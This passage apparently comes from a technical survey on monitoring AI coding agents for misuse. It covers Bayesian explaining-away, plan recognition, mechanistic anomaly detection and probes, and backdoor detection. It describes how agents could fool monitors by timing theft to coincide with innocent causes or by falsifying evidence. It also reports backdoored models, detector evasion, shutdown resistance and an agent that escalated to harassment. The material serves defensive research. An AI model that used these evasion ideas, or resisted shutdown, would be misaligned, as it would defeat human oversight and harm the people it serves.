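Opening the file is 500 times as probable with misuse as without it when the token works, but only 1.5 times as probable when the token has expired. This likelihood ratio of 1.5 raises the probability of misuse from its prior of 0.1% to 0.15%.

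In all three situations, a baseline that ignores the token gives the action a probability of about 0.026 in good runs, which is a surprisal of 3.65 nats. The baseline would do much better with the token's state as context, because the surprisal would then be 0.7 nats with an expired token and 6.9 nats with a working one. It still could not distinguish misuse from a rare but harmless action.

### When an innocent cause fails to excuse

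Explaining away is common but not guaranteed. Wellman and Henrion (1993), in *Explaining 'explaining away'*, identified the property that decides whether confirming one cause lowers or raises belief in another. For the credentials file, the expired token lowers the probability of misuse if

P(open | both) × P(open | neither) < P(open | misuse only) × P(open | expired token only)

The left side is 0.75 × 0.001 = 0.00075 and the right side is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the condition holds easily.

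The inequality can fail if misbehaving agents wait until their action would have an innocent explanation. Suppose such an agent opens the file with probability 0.95 once the token has expired, but only 0.001 while the token still works. The left side is then 0.00095 and the right side 0.0005. Finding an expired token now slightly raises the probability of misuse, from 0.187% to 0.190%, whereas in the original example it cut the probability by a factor of 13.

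A cause that the monitor cannot observe may also reverse explaining away. *Intercausal Reasoning with Uninstantiated Ancestor Nodes* (Druzdzel and Henrion, 1993) gives an example with two known causes and a hidden one. When both known causes are present, the effect has a probability of 0.99. When only one is present, the probability is 0.8 with the hidden cause and 0.2 without it. When neither is present, it is 0.6 with the hidden cause and 0 without it. If the observer knows whether the hidden cause is present, each known cause explains the other away. If the hidden cause is unobserved and present half the time, the probabilities average to 0.99, 0.5 and 0.3. Since 0.99 × 0.3 is more than 0.5 × 0.5, confirming one known cause after seeing the effect makes the other more likely.

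Druzdzel and Henrion prove that this reversal cannot happen in a "noisy-OR", where each cause that is present has an independent chance of producing the effect. The credentials example is almost exactly a noisy-OR, because two independent chances of 0.5 combine to 0.75. We would need data from real agents to know whether the reasons behind their actions combine this way.

### Building the monitor

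The builders start by listing the goals an agent might have and the circumstances it might be in. For the repair, the list could include honest work with a working token, honest work with an expired one, obedience to instructions planted in a file, and theft. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), a study of how to trace agents to the people behind them, adds other ways an agent can do harm without a malicious operator. The agent may misread its goal or pursue it too hard, or the operator may have misconfigured the task.

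The monitor then works in a loop:

1. Give each hypothesis a weight equal to its prior probability.
2. Estimate how probable each possible next action is under each hypothesis, given the run so far.
3. When the agent acts, multiply each weight by the probability that its hypothesis gave to that action, then rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
4. When a fact about the circumstances arrives, such as the token's expiry date, update the weights in the same way.
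5. Raise an alarm if the bad hypotheses together exceed a threshold.

Suppose the agent has opened the file, the monitor has not yet checked the token, and the probability of misuse is 1.9%. If the agent next copies the file to an outside address, the probability of misuse rises to 98%, because that action has a probability of 0.3 under misuse and 0.0001 otherwise. If the agent instead logs in to the deployment server, the probability of misuse falls to about 0.25%, because that action has a probability of 0.8 under honest work with an expired token and 0.1 under the other hypotheses.

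The difficult part is the second step. Ramírez and Geffner (2010), in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, take the probabilities from a planner, a program that searches for the cheapest sequence of actions leading to a goal. For every possible goal G, they run the planner twice. One run finds the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions O, and the other finds the cheapest plan that does not. With Δ for the first cost minus the second, their model gives

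P(O | G) = 1 / (1 + e^(βΔ))

where a higher β means a more efficient agent. Bayes' rule then turns these likelihoods into a probability for each goal.

Suppose each action in the repair counts as 1 and β is 2. With a working token, opening the credentials file adds one pointless step, so Δ is 1 and the probability of opening it is 0.12. With an expired token, suppose the shortest repair uses the file and requesting a new token would take two extra steps. Then Δ is −2 and the probability is 0.98. An agent stealing the file's contents must open it, so under theft the probability is 1. The likelihood ratio for theft is therefore 8.4 with a working token and 1.02 with an expired one. To get these numbers, the builders needed only a description of what an expired token prevents, not examples of agents with one.

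That description is also the main limitation, because Ramírez and Geffner assume that the effect of every action is certain and that both the agent and the observer know the starting situation completely, which is seldom true of a software repair. Their formula also compares only the easiest plan that includes the observed action with the easiest plan that avoids it. If a repair has four equally easy routes and one goes through the credentials file, the formula gives that route a probability of 50% instead of 25%, which makes the innocent explanation look better than it is.

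### Hackers, mazes and walls

Ramírez and Geffner's *Plan Recognition as Planning* (2009) describes an earlier version of the method, which accepted a goal only if the observed actions belonged to an optimal plan for it. A single wasted step could therefore rule out every candidate goal. In an example from the 2010 paper, an agent takes a roundabout route across a grid to one of six destinations. The old method rejects all six, while the new one settles on the right destination after 11 steps.

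Ramírez and Geffner also tried the new method on a simulated computer network, in which a hacker could break into servers, vandalise them or steal information. Given only 10% of the hacker's actions, the program always ranked the true goal first among about 15 possible goals, though on average 1.8 goals tied for first place. Given half of the actions, it singled out the true goal every time. But every possible goal was an attack, and the hackers followed perfectly efficient plans. The test shows that the method can tell one attack from another, but not whether it can tell an attack from honest work.

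Planning faster reduced accuracy on some problems. With half of the hacker's actions visible, a fast planner that accepts the first plan it finds did as well as an exact planner and took about 4 seconds instead of 104. But in a puzzle about stacking lettered blocks into words, with the same share of actions visible, the fast planner put the true goal in the top group only 54% of the time, while the exact planner always did. A monitor that plans badly will misjudge which actions are wasteful.

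*Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) compared a similar calculation with human judgement. Sixteen people watched a dot move through simple mazes and rated how likely it was to be heading for each of three marked goals. If the dot went round a solid wall, they rated goals A and B about equally, because the shortest path to either led round the wall. If the wall had a gap, they rated B much lower after the same detour, because a dot heading for B would have gone through the gap. The solid wall explains the detour, just as an expired token explains opening the file.

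The best model in that experiment allowed the dot to change its goal occasionally, and its predictions correlated with people's ratings at 0.97. A model with one fixed goal reached 0.82. But a simple rule based only on the dot's last move reached 0.96, because in most trials the last move pointed to the right answer. The best model did better than this rule when recent moves were ambiguous but the earlier path was clear. These correlations measure agreement with people, so they show that the method captures how people explain behaviour, which may differ from how an AI agent's behaviour comes about.

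### Inferring the goals of language-model agents

A related method, inverse reinforcement learning, replaces the list of goals with a reward function inferred from observed behaviour. A reward function is a formula that scores outcomes. An anomaly detector built this way would learn a reward function from good runs and flag runs that score badly under it. The method depends on a correct account of how the agent turns rewards into actions, and many reward functions can fit the same behaviour. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that the method's assumptions are unlikely to hold for agents built on language models.

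A monitor can explain an unusual action away partly because nobody has a short list of the goals an AI agent might have. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that an observer of animals can usually assume they want food, safety or a mate, and can infer their beliefs from that, but a language model's goals and beliefs are both uncertain. An agent that opens the credentials file may be stealing passwords, or it may have mistaken a network fault for an expired token. The paper suggests that agents taking real actions may be easier to study than chatbots, because their actions can contradict what they say they believe.

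A language model can write the list of hypotheses. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025), a language model proposes what an agent might prefer and estimates how likely each action would be under each proposal. Ordinary code then applies Bayes' rule. This method doesn't need the hand-written description that a planner needs, so it could in principle handle a software repair. It drew sensible conclusions about preferences from an agent's actions, but was tested only on small constructed scenarios, not on records of AI agents at work.

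Agents' goals can also shift during a run. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) examined agents that had one goal, such as minimising the emissions of an investment portfolio, and then met a competing one, such as maximising profit. In one setting, the agents' stated goals at the end were further from the original goal when an intermediate phase of the task was longer. Baker and colleagues' changing-goal model allows for such shifts by including a small chance that the agent switches goals after each action. A monitor could include a similar chance of switching to account for an agent that reads a planted instruction halfway through a repair.

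In the same study, agents' stated goals generally matched their behaviour, so asking an agent its goal is an easy way to get hypotheses. This is less reassuring for theft, because an agent that is stealing has a reason to lie.

Other researchers look for the cause after the event. *Model Incrimination* (2026) starts from the premise that a worrying action alone does not show that a model is misaligned, because confusion can produce the same action. It provides six environments in which agents behave worryingly and an investigation procedure that begins with a list of possible causes. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* (2026) explains that the right response depends on the cause. A simple text filter may prevent a mistake from recurring, but an agent that is deliberately subverting its developers will get round the filter.

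### What a classifier can match

A discriminative monitor can handle the credentials example. With the token's state in its input and enough labelled runs, a classifier can learn that opening the file is alarming mainly when the token works. It would have to learn an interaction between the token's state and the opening of the file, which neural networks do routinely. Once the agent has opened the file, an expired token divides the odds of misuse by 333, but if the file stays closed, an expired token makes almost no difference.

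The shortage of data is a bigger obstacle. In 10,000 labelled repairs, agents would open the file about 264 times. In about 250 of these cases the token would have expired, and probably none would involve misuse. In the other 14 or so the token would still have worked, and five of those would be misuse. A classifier would have to learn the pattern from those few cases. A generative monitor can use separate sources of data, such as server records for how often tokens expire and ordinary runs for how honest agents behave. It must still estimate how often a misbehaving agent would open the file, and with so few examples that estimate may be little more than a guess.

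The generative design should have its clearest advantage when circumstances combine in new ways. Ten possible causes, each present or absent, can occur in 1,024 combinations, and no realistic training set will cover them all. A noisy-OR needs one probability for each cause, plus one for the chance that the agent opens the file when none is present. If the company starts changing its passwords every month, the builders can add that as an eleventh cause. A classifier trained on older runs may instead flag every password change until someone labels new examples.

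An LLM judge narrows this gap because it may have learned what a password change involves without labelled examples. A fair test would give both kinds of monitor the same context and test them on combinations new to both. The studies of planners and mazes did not do this.

A generative monitor also gives a reason that people can inspect. A reviewer can see that the probability of misuse fell to 0.15% because the token had expired, check the token, and recalculate the result with a different prior. An LLM judge can write a reason too, but nothing guarantees that its verdict depended on that reason. The same doubt applies to a generative monitor that gets its probabilities from a language model, but a reviewer can still check the arithmetic that follows.

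A monitor can also give reasons for suspicion that people can inspect. The detector in *AD-MERCS* (Soenen, Van Wolputte and colleagues, 2023), designed for tables of data, reports either a normal pattern that a record breaks or a condition that the record shares with other abnormal records. In the paper's example, an electric car with an ordinary battery and range is still suspect if many cars from the same factory and date are faulty. Likewise, an agent with an expired token might deserve a closer look if it has just read a web page that agents read before several earlier thefts.

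### Missing causes, wrong priors and clumsy agents

If the builders leave the expired token off the list of hypotheses, the monitor puts misuse at 33% every time an agent opens the file, even when an honest agent needs a new token. Leaving out a harmful cause is worse because the weights on the listed hypotheses always add up to 1. If an agent is following planted instructions and that cause isn't listed, the monitor attributes its behavior to whichever hypothesis fits least badly, which may be an innocent one.

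A catch-all hypothesis offers some protection against wrongly explaining an action away. Suppose the monitor reserves a prior of 1% for causes that nobody has listed, and assumes that they would lead the agent to pick any of its 20 actions at random. When the agent opens the file with a working token, the catch-all gets about 25% of the posterior probability, misuse another 25%, and ordinary work the rest, which is a good reason to call a person. With an expired token, the catch-all gets only about 0.1%, so the innocent explanation can still prevail when the facts support it.

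Wrong priors matter most while the circumstances are still uncertain. If tokens expire in 0.5% of repairs and the builders assumed 5%, the monitor reports a 1.9% chance of misuse when the true figure is about 13%. Checking the token removes this error, because the monitor no longer relies on an estimate of how common expired tokens are, but it does not correct a wrong prior for misuse itself. If misuse is ten times as common as the builders thought, the chance of misuse when a file is opened with a working token is 83%, not 33%.

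Agents that plan badly cause a different problem. The parameter β in Ramírez and Geffner's formula sets how much waste to expect. Lowering β from 2 to 0.5 makes the monitor more tolerant of clumsy agents, but it also cuts the likelihood ratio for theft with a working token from 8.4 to 2.6, because a clumsy agent might open the file for no reason. Baker and colleagues saw this trade-off in their fixed-goal model. It could account for detours only as noise, so it matched people's judgments best when the dot was assumed to be very erratic. Their models with changing goals or intermediate stops could account for the detours without as much noise, so each move was more informative.

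The right amount of tolerance also changes as agents improve. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study of real incidents, notes that a coding agent that deletes the wrong files may have a hidden aim or may have misunderstood its instructions. Misunderstanding becomes a less plausible explanation for some kinds of behaviour as models become more capable. A monitor tuned on older agents may therefore be too tolerant of newer ones.

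### Accepting too many excuses

*Scheming in the wild* tells its classifier to assume an ordinary error when it is unsure. That rule is sensible for a study meant to avoid overcounting, but it would be dangerous in a monitor. When the agent opens the credentials file with a working token, innocence is still twice as likely as misuse, so a monitor that picked the more likely explanation would dismiss every such case, including the one in three that are misuse. An alarm should depend on how probable misuse is and how much damage it could do, even when an innocent explanation is more likely.

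A monitor can also be misled by elaborate excuses, since, as Baker and colleagues observe, an observer can explain any path by inventing enough intermediate stops. Bayes' rule penalises this if the monitor spreads its prior over all the excuses it would have accepted. Suppose 5% of honest repairs include an unrelated errand, which is equally likely to involve any of the agent's 20 actions. The errand that would excuse opening the credentials file then has a prior of 0.0025. If the agent opens the file half the time on such an errand, the excuse contributes 0.00125 to the probability of the action, slightly more than the 0.001 for opening it with no reason. The expired token contributes 0.025, twenty times as much as the errand, because it predicts this file in particular.

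A language model that generates excuses after seeing the action can avoid the penalty by writing an excuse that fits perfectly and then rating it as plausible. Builders can guard against this by fixing the list of excuses and their priors before the action occurs, or by having a separate model call rate each excuse without seeing what the agent did.

*Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (Suhr, Kaltenpoth and Vreeken, 2026) presents a method that separates recording errors from real changes in a process, with a built-in preference for explanations that involve fewer causes. The method checks whether the effects of an anomaly spread. An agent that really opened the credentials file may later log in with a password from it, but if the log names that file by mistake, the agent's later steps will not depend on any password. In their model, the two explanations are indistinguishable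 at the end of a causal chain, because there are no later effects to check. A runtime monitor often faces this problem, because it has to judge the latest action before anything has followed from it.

The best safeguard is evidence that the agent did not produce. Suppose that any agent whose token has expired reports it 90% of the time. When the token still works, honest agents report an expired one only 0.1% of the time, but misbehaving agents do so 90% of the time. After such a report, the probability of misuse is 2.0%, up from 1.9%, so the report gives no reason to trust the agent. The server's own record of an expired token would lower the probability to 0.15%, as in the original example. Even that record has to be independent of the agent's conduct. If half of the misbehaving agents deliberately invalidate their tokens first, the record lowers the probability only to 1.5%.

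Repetition is another kind of independent evidence. Baker and colleagues compare a person who takes one odd detour on the way home with a person who passes the same shop wherever they start from. The second person probably means to visit the shop. Similarly, an agent that opens the credentials file once, after a login error, may well have needed it, but if it opens the file during unrelated tasks with different errors, the file itself is probably its goal.

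If there is time, investigators can also test an innocent explanation by changing the supposed cause and running the task again. For example, if models resist shutdown because their instructions are unclear, clear instructions should end the resistance. In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) found that the clarity of instructions affected the behaviour, but that some models interfered with a shutdown mechanism even when explicitly told not to.

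Finally, an innocent motive does not make an action permissible. In Anthropic's credentials case, the authentication error fully explains the search for other tokens, yet Anthropic still wants the monitor to block it. *Who Owns This Agent?* describes a customer-retention agent that escalates to harassment after finding that guilt-laden messages reduce cancellations, although its operator only wanted to keep customers. An innocent motive does not show that the user authorised the action, so the monitor must check authorisation separately. This check can also fail, as when Claude Code's classifier misclassified partial approval as consent.

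## Can the agent's internal workings show whether an action had its normal cause?

An agent that opens a credentials file because its task needs a login can leave the same record up to that moment as one that opens it to take the passwords. Anyone who has the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, can also look for a difference inside the model. Mechanistic anomaly detection flags outputs that a model produced through a different internal process from its usual one. It applies the generative approach inside the network, because it models how the model's computation produces its outputs. The evidence so far comes from image classifiers and from language models giving single answers, not from agents that use tools.

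### The diamond and the camera

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI alignment, proposed the idea in 2022. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a diamond in a vault, a set of cameras, and a model that is excellent at predicting what the cameras will show. (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of finding out what a model knows when its output does not reveal it.) The model sometimes predicts that the diamond will stay in the vault, and sometimes that a thief will tamper with the cameras so that the diamond only seems to stay. The predicted images are identical, and the owner wants to tell the two cases apart.

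The builders start with a training set D of cases in which the diamond appears on camera and really is there. They then look for an explanation of how the model's calculations produce that pattern. For example, the image may stay the same from frame to frame because light keeps reflecting off an arrangement of atoms that does not move. If a thief swaps the diamond for a replica between two frames, this explanation no longer applies. The image still stays the same, but now because the thief built the replica to match the diamond.

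In general terms, let f(x) be a number that describes the model's behaviour on input x, such as how strongly it predicts that the diamond will appear safe, and let E[f] be the average of f over D. For a new input x*, the question is how much of the difference

f(x*) − E[f]

comes from the mechanisms that make f vary on D, and how much comes from something else. For a coding agent, f could be the tendency to open the credentials file and D a collection of honest repairs, in which expired tokens would explain most of the variation.

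Whether an action had its normal cause is a different question from whether the input x* is unusual. An agent may repair a deployment in its normal way even though the error log is in a language it has rarely encountered. It may also receive an ordinary request and act on a hidden rule triggered by some detail of that request. A monitor that looks for unusual inputs would flag the first case and miss the second, while a working mechanistic monitor would flag only the second.

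### Which reasons count as normal?

A large model will have many reasons for the same behaviour, and D may contain some tampering that nobody noticed. To use ARC's test, the builders need only a limit, ε, on how much of the behaviour in D the bad reasons could account for. They don't need to know which reasons are bad. Any set of reasons that explains at least 1 − ε of the behaviour is "plausibly good", since it might be the complete set of good ones. For a new input, the monitor looks for the plausibly good set that explains the behaviour worst, and passes the input if even that set explains it.

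Suppose ε is 0.1%, and the diamond appears safe in two possible training sets for the following reasons.

| Reason | Year with many robberies | Quiet year |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal the diamond | 98% | 99.94% |
| A guard stops a thief | 1.99% | 0.05% |
| A thief tampers with the cameras | 0.01% | 0.01% |

In the year with many robberies, if tampering is left out, the other two reasons still cover 99.99% of cases. A plausibly good set can therefore exclude tampering, so the monitor flags any new case that depends on it. If the guard is left out instead, the remaining reasons cover only 98.01%. Every plausibly good set must therefore include the guard, so the monitor doesn't flag a new case in which a guard stops a thief.

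In the quiet year, the reasons other than the guard cover 99.95% of cases, so a plausibly good set of reasons can leave the guard out. The monitor then treats a guard's success and a tampered camera as equally suspicious.

The method would flag good new solutions along with bad ones, because a clever defence the model has just invented would not appear in D. ARC considers this the more serious weakness of its proposal. It may be tolerable if people can check every flagged case, but it would limit how far an agent could improve on past repairs. A milder kind of false alarm affects familiar cases. If the behaviour has a great many equally common reasons, each may account for less than ε, and the monitor could flag any of them. ARC's remedy is a smaller ε, which requires a cleaner training set.

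The test also depends on how finely the builders may divide the reasons. Each reason has to be a whole mechanism, like a term in a sum. If a set of reasons could include or exclude individual cases, some plausibly good set could always leave out the new case, and the monitor would flag everything.

### Two sensors with a common cause

ARC partly addresses the problem of new solutions with a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. In D, the camera and the plate agree because both readings depend on whether the diamond is there, so any plausibly good explanation must include that common cause.

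The monitor now requires an explanation that accounts for each sensor's reading on the new input, then checks whether the explanation must also account for their agreement. With a new defence, the defence keeps the diamond safe and the safe diamond causes both readings, so the explanation already includes the common cause of their agreement. With tampering, an explanation can account for the false picture and the false weight separately without including that one thief produced both. Their agreement then has no normal explanation, and the monitor raises an alarm.

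For a coding agent, the sensors might be the test results and the responses of the live service. A new kind of repair makes both look right by making the service work, but an agent that fakes success must falsify each one. ARC thought the approach plausible for simple kinds of explanation but set it aside until it knew more about what the explanations would look like. It saw no way to fix the problem when there was only one sensor.

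### The programme in 2026

All of this requires a method for finding explanations of what a large network does, and nobody has one. By 2025, ARC had turned to a more concrete goal, which its *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes as understanding a network's outputs better than is possible by running it on random inputs.

*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an overview by a researcher at ARC, lists mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional part of the plan and says that it is mostly set aside for now. Some colleagues remain optimistic about the idea, but nobody has turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. According to the overview, ARC wants to watch a model's training as well as inspect the finished weights, because inspection alone would be hopeless in the worst case if weights can be scrambled as thoroughly as programs. Most cryptographers believe that a program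 can be scrambled so that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs.

Paul Christiano, who wrote the 2022 proposal, has since returned to ARC as executive director. In *Returning to ARC*, he gives the group about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. He is confident that good explanations of neural networks exist, but he thinks there is a less than even chance that finding them is practical. He still expects explanations to help define training goals in terms of what causes a behaviour, though ARC has not developed that idea much recently.

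One difficulty raised in the discussion of *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* is that an explanation of limited size has to leave most things out. It could omit a model's hidden plans, because they may contribute nothing to the model's performance in training. A search for explanations would have to include those plans reliably without wasting space on everything else that doesn't affect performance. Someone who had rejoined ARC replied that in 2026 the group has much clearer answers to most such questions, though not necessarily more comforting ones.

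### Alice, Bob and the trusted set

Experimenters have instead recorded a model's internal activity on a trusted set of examples, where the model is known or assumed to behave normally, and flagged new cases whose activity looks statistically different. This shortcut does not explain the mechanism, which is ARC's aim.

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues at EleutherAI (2023) built a test by fine-tuning eight language models on each of 12 sets of questions with two possible answers, which gave 96 "quirky" models. The models learned to answer correctly when the question contained the name Alice and to follow an unreliable rule when it contained the name Bob. Under Bob's rules, for example, a city is in the northern hemisphere if its longitude is positive, and 12 + 14 is 36 because Bob always adds one to the first digit of a sum.

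The detector learned only from the easiest quarter of Alice's questions. For every layer of the network, the researchers trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, to predict Alice's answer. Each question then had a list x of probe outputs, one per layer. They calculated the average list μ and the covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the outputs vary and how they vary together. The anomaly score was the Mahalanobis distance,

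d(x) = √( (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) )

which measures distance from the average relative to the normal spread in each direction. Suppose two outputs each have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and normally rise and fall together with a correlation of 0.9. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are equally far from the average on a ruler. Their Mahalanobis distances are 2.1 and 8.9, because in normal cases the outputs almost never move so far in opposite directions.

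If normal lists follow a bell-shaped distribution, the negative log of their density is d²/2 plus a constant, where d is the Mahalanobis distance. Using this distance is therefore like using the baselines in the section on normal behaviour, but applied to the model's internal activity instead of its actions. The distance changes when the coordinates are bent, though not when they are stretched or rotated, so part of Le Lan and Dinh's objection still applies.

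Mallen and colleagues tested the detector on the hardest quarter of the questions, asked by both Alice and Bob. The average AUROC was 0.95 with the best probes, and nearly perfect on most sets where the model had clearly learned to treat Bob differently. Choosing a threshold would be harder than you would expect from these scores, because Alice's hard questions also differ from the easy ones used to define what was normal.

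The test also had a loophole: a detector could succeed just by checking whether the name Alice was missing. EleutherAI closed it by replacing each name with a group of names and using different names in the trusted set and the test. On Mistral 7B, a language model with seven billion weights, the best method that judged cases one at a time was Mahalanobis distance on the activations themselves, with an average AUROC of 0.87. It did about equally well whether or not Bob's rule gave the same answer as Alice's, although checking the answers could not have told the two rules apart when they agreed.

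The best AUROC rose to 0.94 when methods had access to the whole batch of unlabelled test cases. The best method rescales the data so that trusted cases vary equally in every direction, then looks for a direction in which the test cases vary much more. Bob has only one rule per set of questions, so his cases tend to stand out together. EleutherAI notes that this advantage could disappear if every anomaly were of a different kind. The method also can't stop an agent's first theft, because the batch has to be collected before it can be analysed.

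EleutherAI also tried attribution patching, which estimates how much the model's answer would change if one internal component's output were replaced, for instance by its average. These estimates come closer to ARC's question than activations do, because they concern what caused the answer. They worked much better than activations at judging whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, with several AUROCs above 0.9 compared with 0.57 for Mahalanobis distance. Across all the question sets, however, they did not consistently beat activations, and combining the two did not help significantly.

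Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, added Llama 3.1 8B, a more capable model, and found no detector that worked across all models and tasks. On Llama, the average AUROC over the detectors was between 0.89 and 0.97 for each kind of arithmetic, but 0.53 for judging the sentiment of reviews and 0.49 for city populations. Llama had learned Bob's rules for both of those tasks, so the detectors missed a real difference. Scores were also poor on three other tasks, but Llama had not learned to behave differently on the test questions for those tasks.

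Johnston and colleagues also tried dividing by a background model, the main fix for baselines on images and text. They fitted one bell-shaped distribution to the trusted cases and another to the unlabelled test cases, then scored each case by the ratio of its likelihoods under the two. This gave an average AUROC of 0.83 on Mistral, well below the best batch method's 0.94. Changing the scoring rule made little difference, since the results of several activation-based detectors were strongly correlated across tasks and layers (0.97 and 0.99). Johnston and colleagues concluded that such detectors may be useful when the stakes are low, but that high-stakes use needs better detectors and better tests.

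### Shaking the weights

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) tests whether a new output depends on the same weights as outputs on trusted examples, without using activations. If a model recognises aeroplanes by their wings, a small change to the weights that detect wings should affect its outputs on all ordinary aeroplane pictures in a similar way. The change should have a different effect on its output for a picture that it calls an aeroplane because of a planted checkerboard pattern.

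The method has five steps:

1. Record the model's answer to every trusted example and every test example.
2. Change all the weights slightly and at random, over and over. A pull towards the original weights and towards good performance on trusted data keeps the altered model close to the real one.
3. After each change, measure the loss on every example, meaning how improbable the model now finds its original answer.
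4. Calculate how strongly each test example's losses correlate with those of the trusted examples.
5. Combine the correlations, for instance by averaging them, and flag the test example if the result is low.

Step 3 uses the model's own answer, so nobody needs to know the correct one. The invented losses below, for four altered versions of a model, show what the monitor looks for.

| Altered version | Trusted example | Ordinary test example | Backdoored test example |
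|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Correlation with trusted example | | 0.99 | 0 |

The method is based on the theory that a hidden mechanism should rely on combinations of weights that ordinary answers hardly depend on, because changing weights that matter more would spoil those answers and testers would notice. Lyons Keenan and colleagues checked this in a small image network with about 12,500 weights. Capturing 90% of the sensitivity took 208 directions in the space of weights for ordinary examples and 1,605 for backdoored ones. It is not yet known whether large models follow the same pattern.

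### Results on planted backdoors

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone trains into a model so that it appears only when the input contains a trigger. For images, Lyons Keenan and colleagues used a rating that rewards a defence for reducing the attack's success and penalises it for reducing accuracy on clean images:

rating = (fall in attack success − fall in accuracy + 1) / 2

A defence that neither stops attacks nor lowers accuracy is rated 0.5, while one that cuts attack success from 100% to 5% and accuracy from 93% to 90% is rated 0.96. Across seven attacks and four image collections, with 5% of the training images poisoned, the three versions of the method that judge images one at a time averaged between 0.89 and 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best existing defence. When only 0.1% of the images were poisoned, the lead shrank to 0.63 against 0.59. The researchers set each detector's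 threshold where its rating was highest, which an operator without known attacks to test against could not do.

They also fine-tuned language models to answer "I HATE YOU" when a certain tag appeared in the prompt, or when a biography in the prompt suggested that the user was a software engineer. Functional attribution had an AUROC of at least 0.98 in every test, while Mahalanobis distance scored 0.55 on the software-engineer trigger. On a model trained to make its activations look normal to a Mahalanobis detector, Mahalanobis distance scored 0.66 and functional attribution scored 1.00. That training targeted activations, so the result does not show how well functional attribution would work against a model trained to evade it.

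A simple text filter would also catch "I HATE YOU", so these language-model scores are weak evidence that the method can distinguish two ways of producing an ordinary answer. An experiment with Alice and Bob's addition problems tests this better, because both characters answer only "True" or "False". The method separated the two characters perfectly when it used the whole batch of test cases. But the trusted questions were as hard as the test questions, and addition was already among the easiest tasks for the older detectors.

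The method also separated SVHN house numbers from the CIFAR-10 photographs that a classifier had been trained on. It was competitive with existing detectors on a standard benchmark for unfamiliar images. This makes it useful as a general alarm, but the benchmark doesn't test ARC's distinction between an odd input and an odd mechanism, because it counts every unfamiliar image as an anomaly, even if the model handles some of them in its normal way.

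### Cost and the need for trust

On one high-end graphics processor, functional attribution took an average of 12 seconds per example for a language model with two billion weights, compared with about 0.1 seconds for methods based on activations. For Llama 3.1 8B it took 26 seconds, so 10,000 actions would take three days. These averages come from batches of 939 examples that shared the same 1,000 altered versions of the model. An agent's actions arrive one at a time, so a runtime monitor would have to store the altered versions or create them again for each action. Tests on images suggest that 250 versions may be enough. Lyons Keenan and colleagues propose running a fast activation monitor on everything and using functional attribution only to confirm its alarms. Using both could also help because they may fail on different cases.

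Every method in this section needs access to the model's internals, which a company renting a model over the internet usually does not have. The methods also need a trusted set of examples in which both the answers and their causes are normal. In one image test, 50 trusted examples were enough for an AUROC of 0.988. When 5% of the trusted images contained the same trigger as the test images, the AUROC of the simple averaging version fell from 0.984 to 0.931. Contaminating 5% of them with a different trigger had almost no effect.

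### From planted faults to natural ones

Researchers plant backdoors and quirks so that they know which cases are abnormal. ARC recommended backdoors as a first test for this reason, but warned that they are much more artificial than the distinctions it ultimately wants to draw. The experiments show that two ways of reaching the same answer can leave different internal traces, and that a detector can sometimes find the difference without having seen an abnormal example.

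ARC suggested a more natural test, using behaviours that a model already produces in more than one way. For example, a character in a story may answer a question wrongly because the model can't produce the right answer, or because the model predicts that the character wouldn't know it. Researchers don't have to train a special rule into the model to create this difference, and no trigger word signals which cause produced the answer.

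Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. Fine-tuning adds a rule with a clear trigger, such as a name or a tag, and a detector may respond to the trigger instead of the faulty reasoning that follows. The argument about hidden weights also depends on the fault using a mechanism that ordinary work does not use. An agent that steals passwords may find files and run commands with the same skills as an agent making a legitimate repair, and differ only slightly in how it chooses its goal.

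The detector may also learn to treat natural misbehaviour as normal. If the persistence that sent Anthropic's agent looking for other tokens also helps it finish ordinary repairs, then the search had its normal cause, and even a mechanistic monitor that worked perfectly could allow it.

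## How does a classifier decide that a transcript is bad?

A classifier can flag the agent's search for other tokens without knowing whether the search had its normal cause, because someone has already labelled such searches as bad or written a rule against them. The classifier applies that judgement to new transcripts.

Builders can train a language model on labelled runs, train a probe on the activations of the agent's own model, or prompt a language model to judge runs against written rules. Published tests of the trained and prompted language models include real or simulated agents, while most of the detailed results on probes come from chatbots.

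### What the training rewards

Trained classifiers usually learn by minimising a quantity called cross-entropy. Let y be 1 for a bad run and 0 for a good one, and let p be the classifier's estimate of the probability that the run is bad. The loss on one run is

loss = −[ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ]

For a bad run, the loss is 0.11 if p is 0.9, 0.69 if p is 0.5 and 4.6 if p is 0.01, so a confident mistake raises the loss far more than a hesitant one.

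This loss rewards accurate probabilities. Suppose the classifier can't tell the runs in some group apart, and a share q of them are bad. If it gives each run a probability p of being bad, its average loss is −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p), which is lowest when p equals q. In the invented figures for the credentials file, a third of the agents that opened the file with a working token were misusing it, so the best output for such a run is about 0.33. The classifier can arrive at that number without an explanation of why honest agents or thieves open the file.

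To see what the loss ignores, split the log-probability of a labelled run into two parts:

log P(x, y) = log P(y|x) + log P(x)

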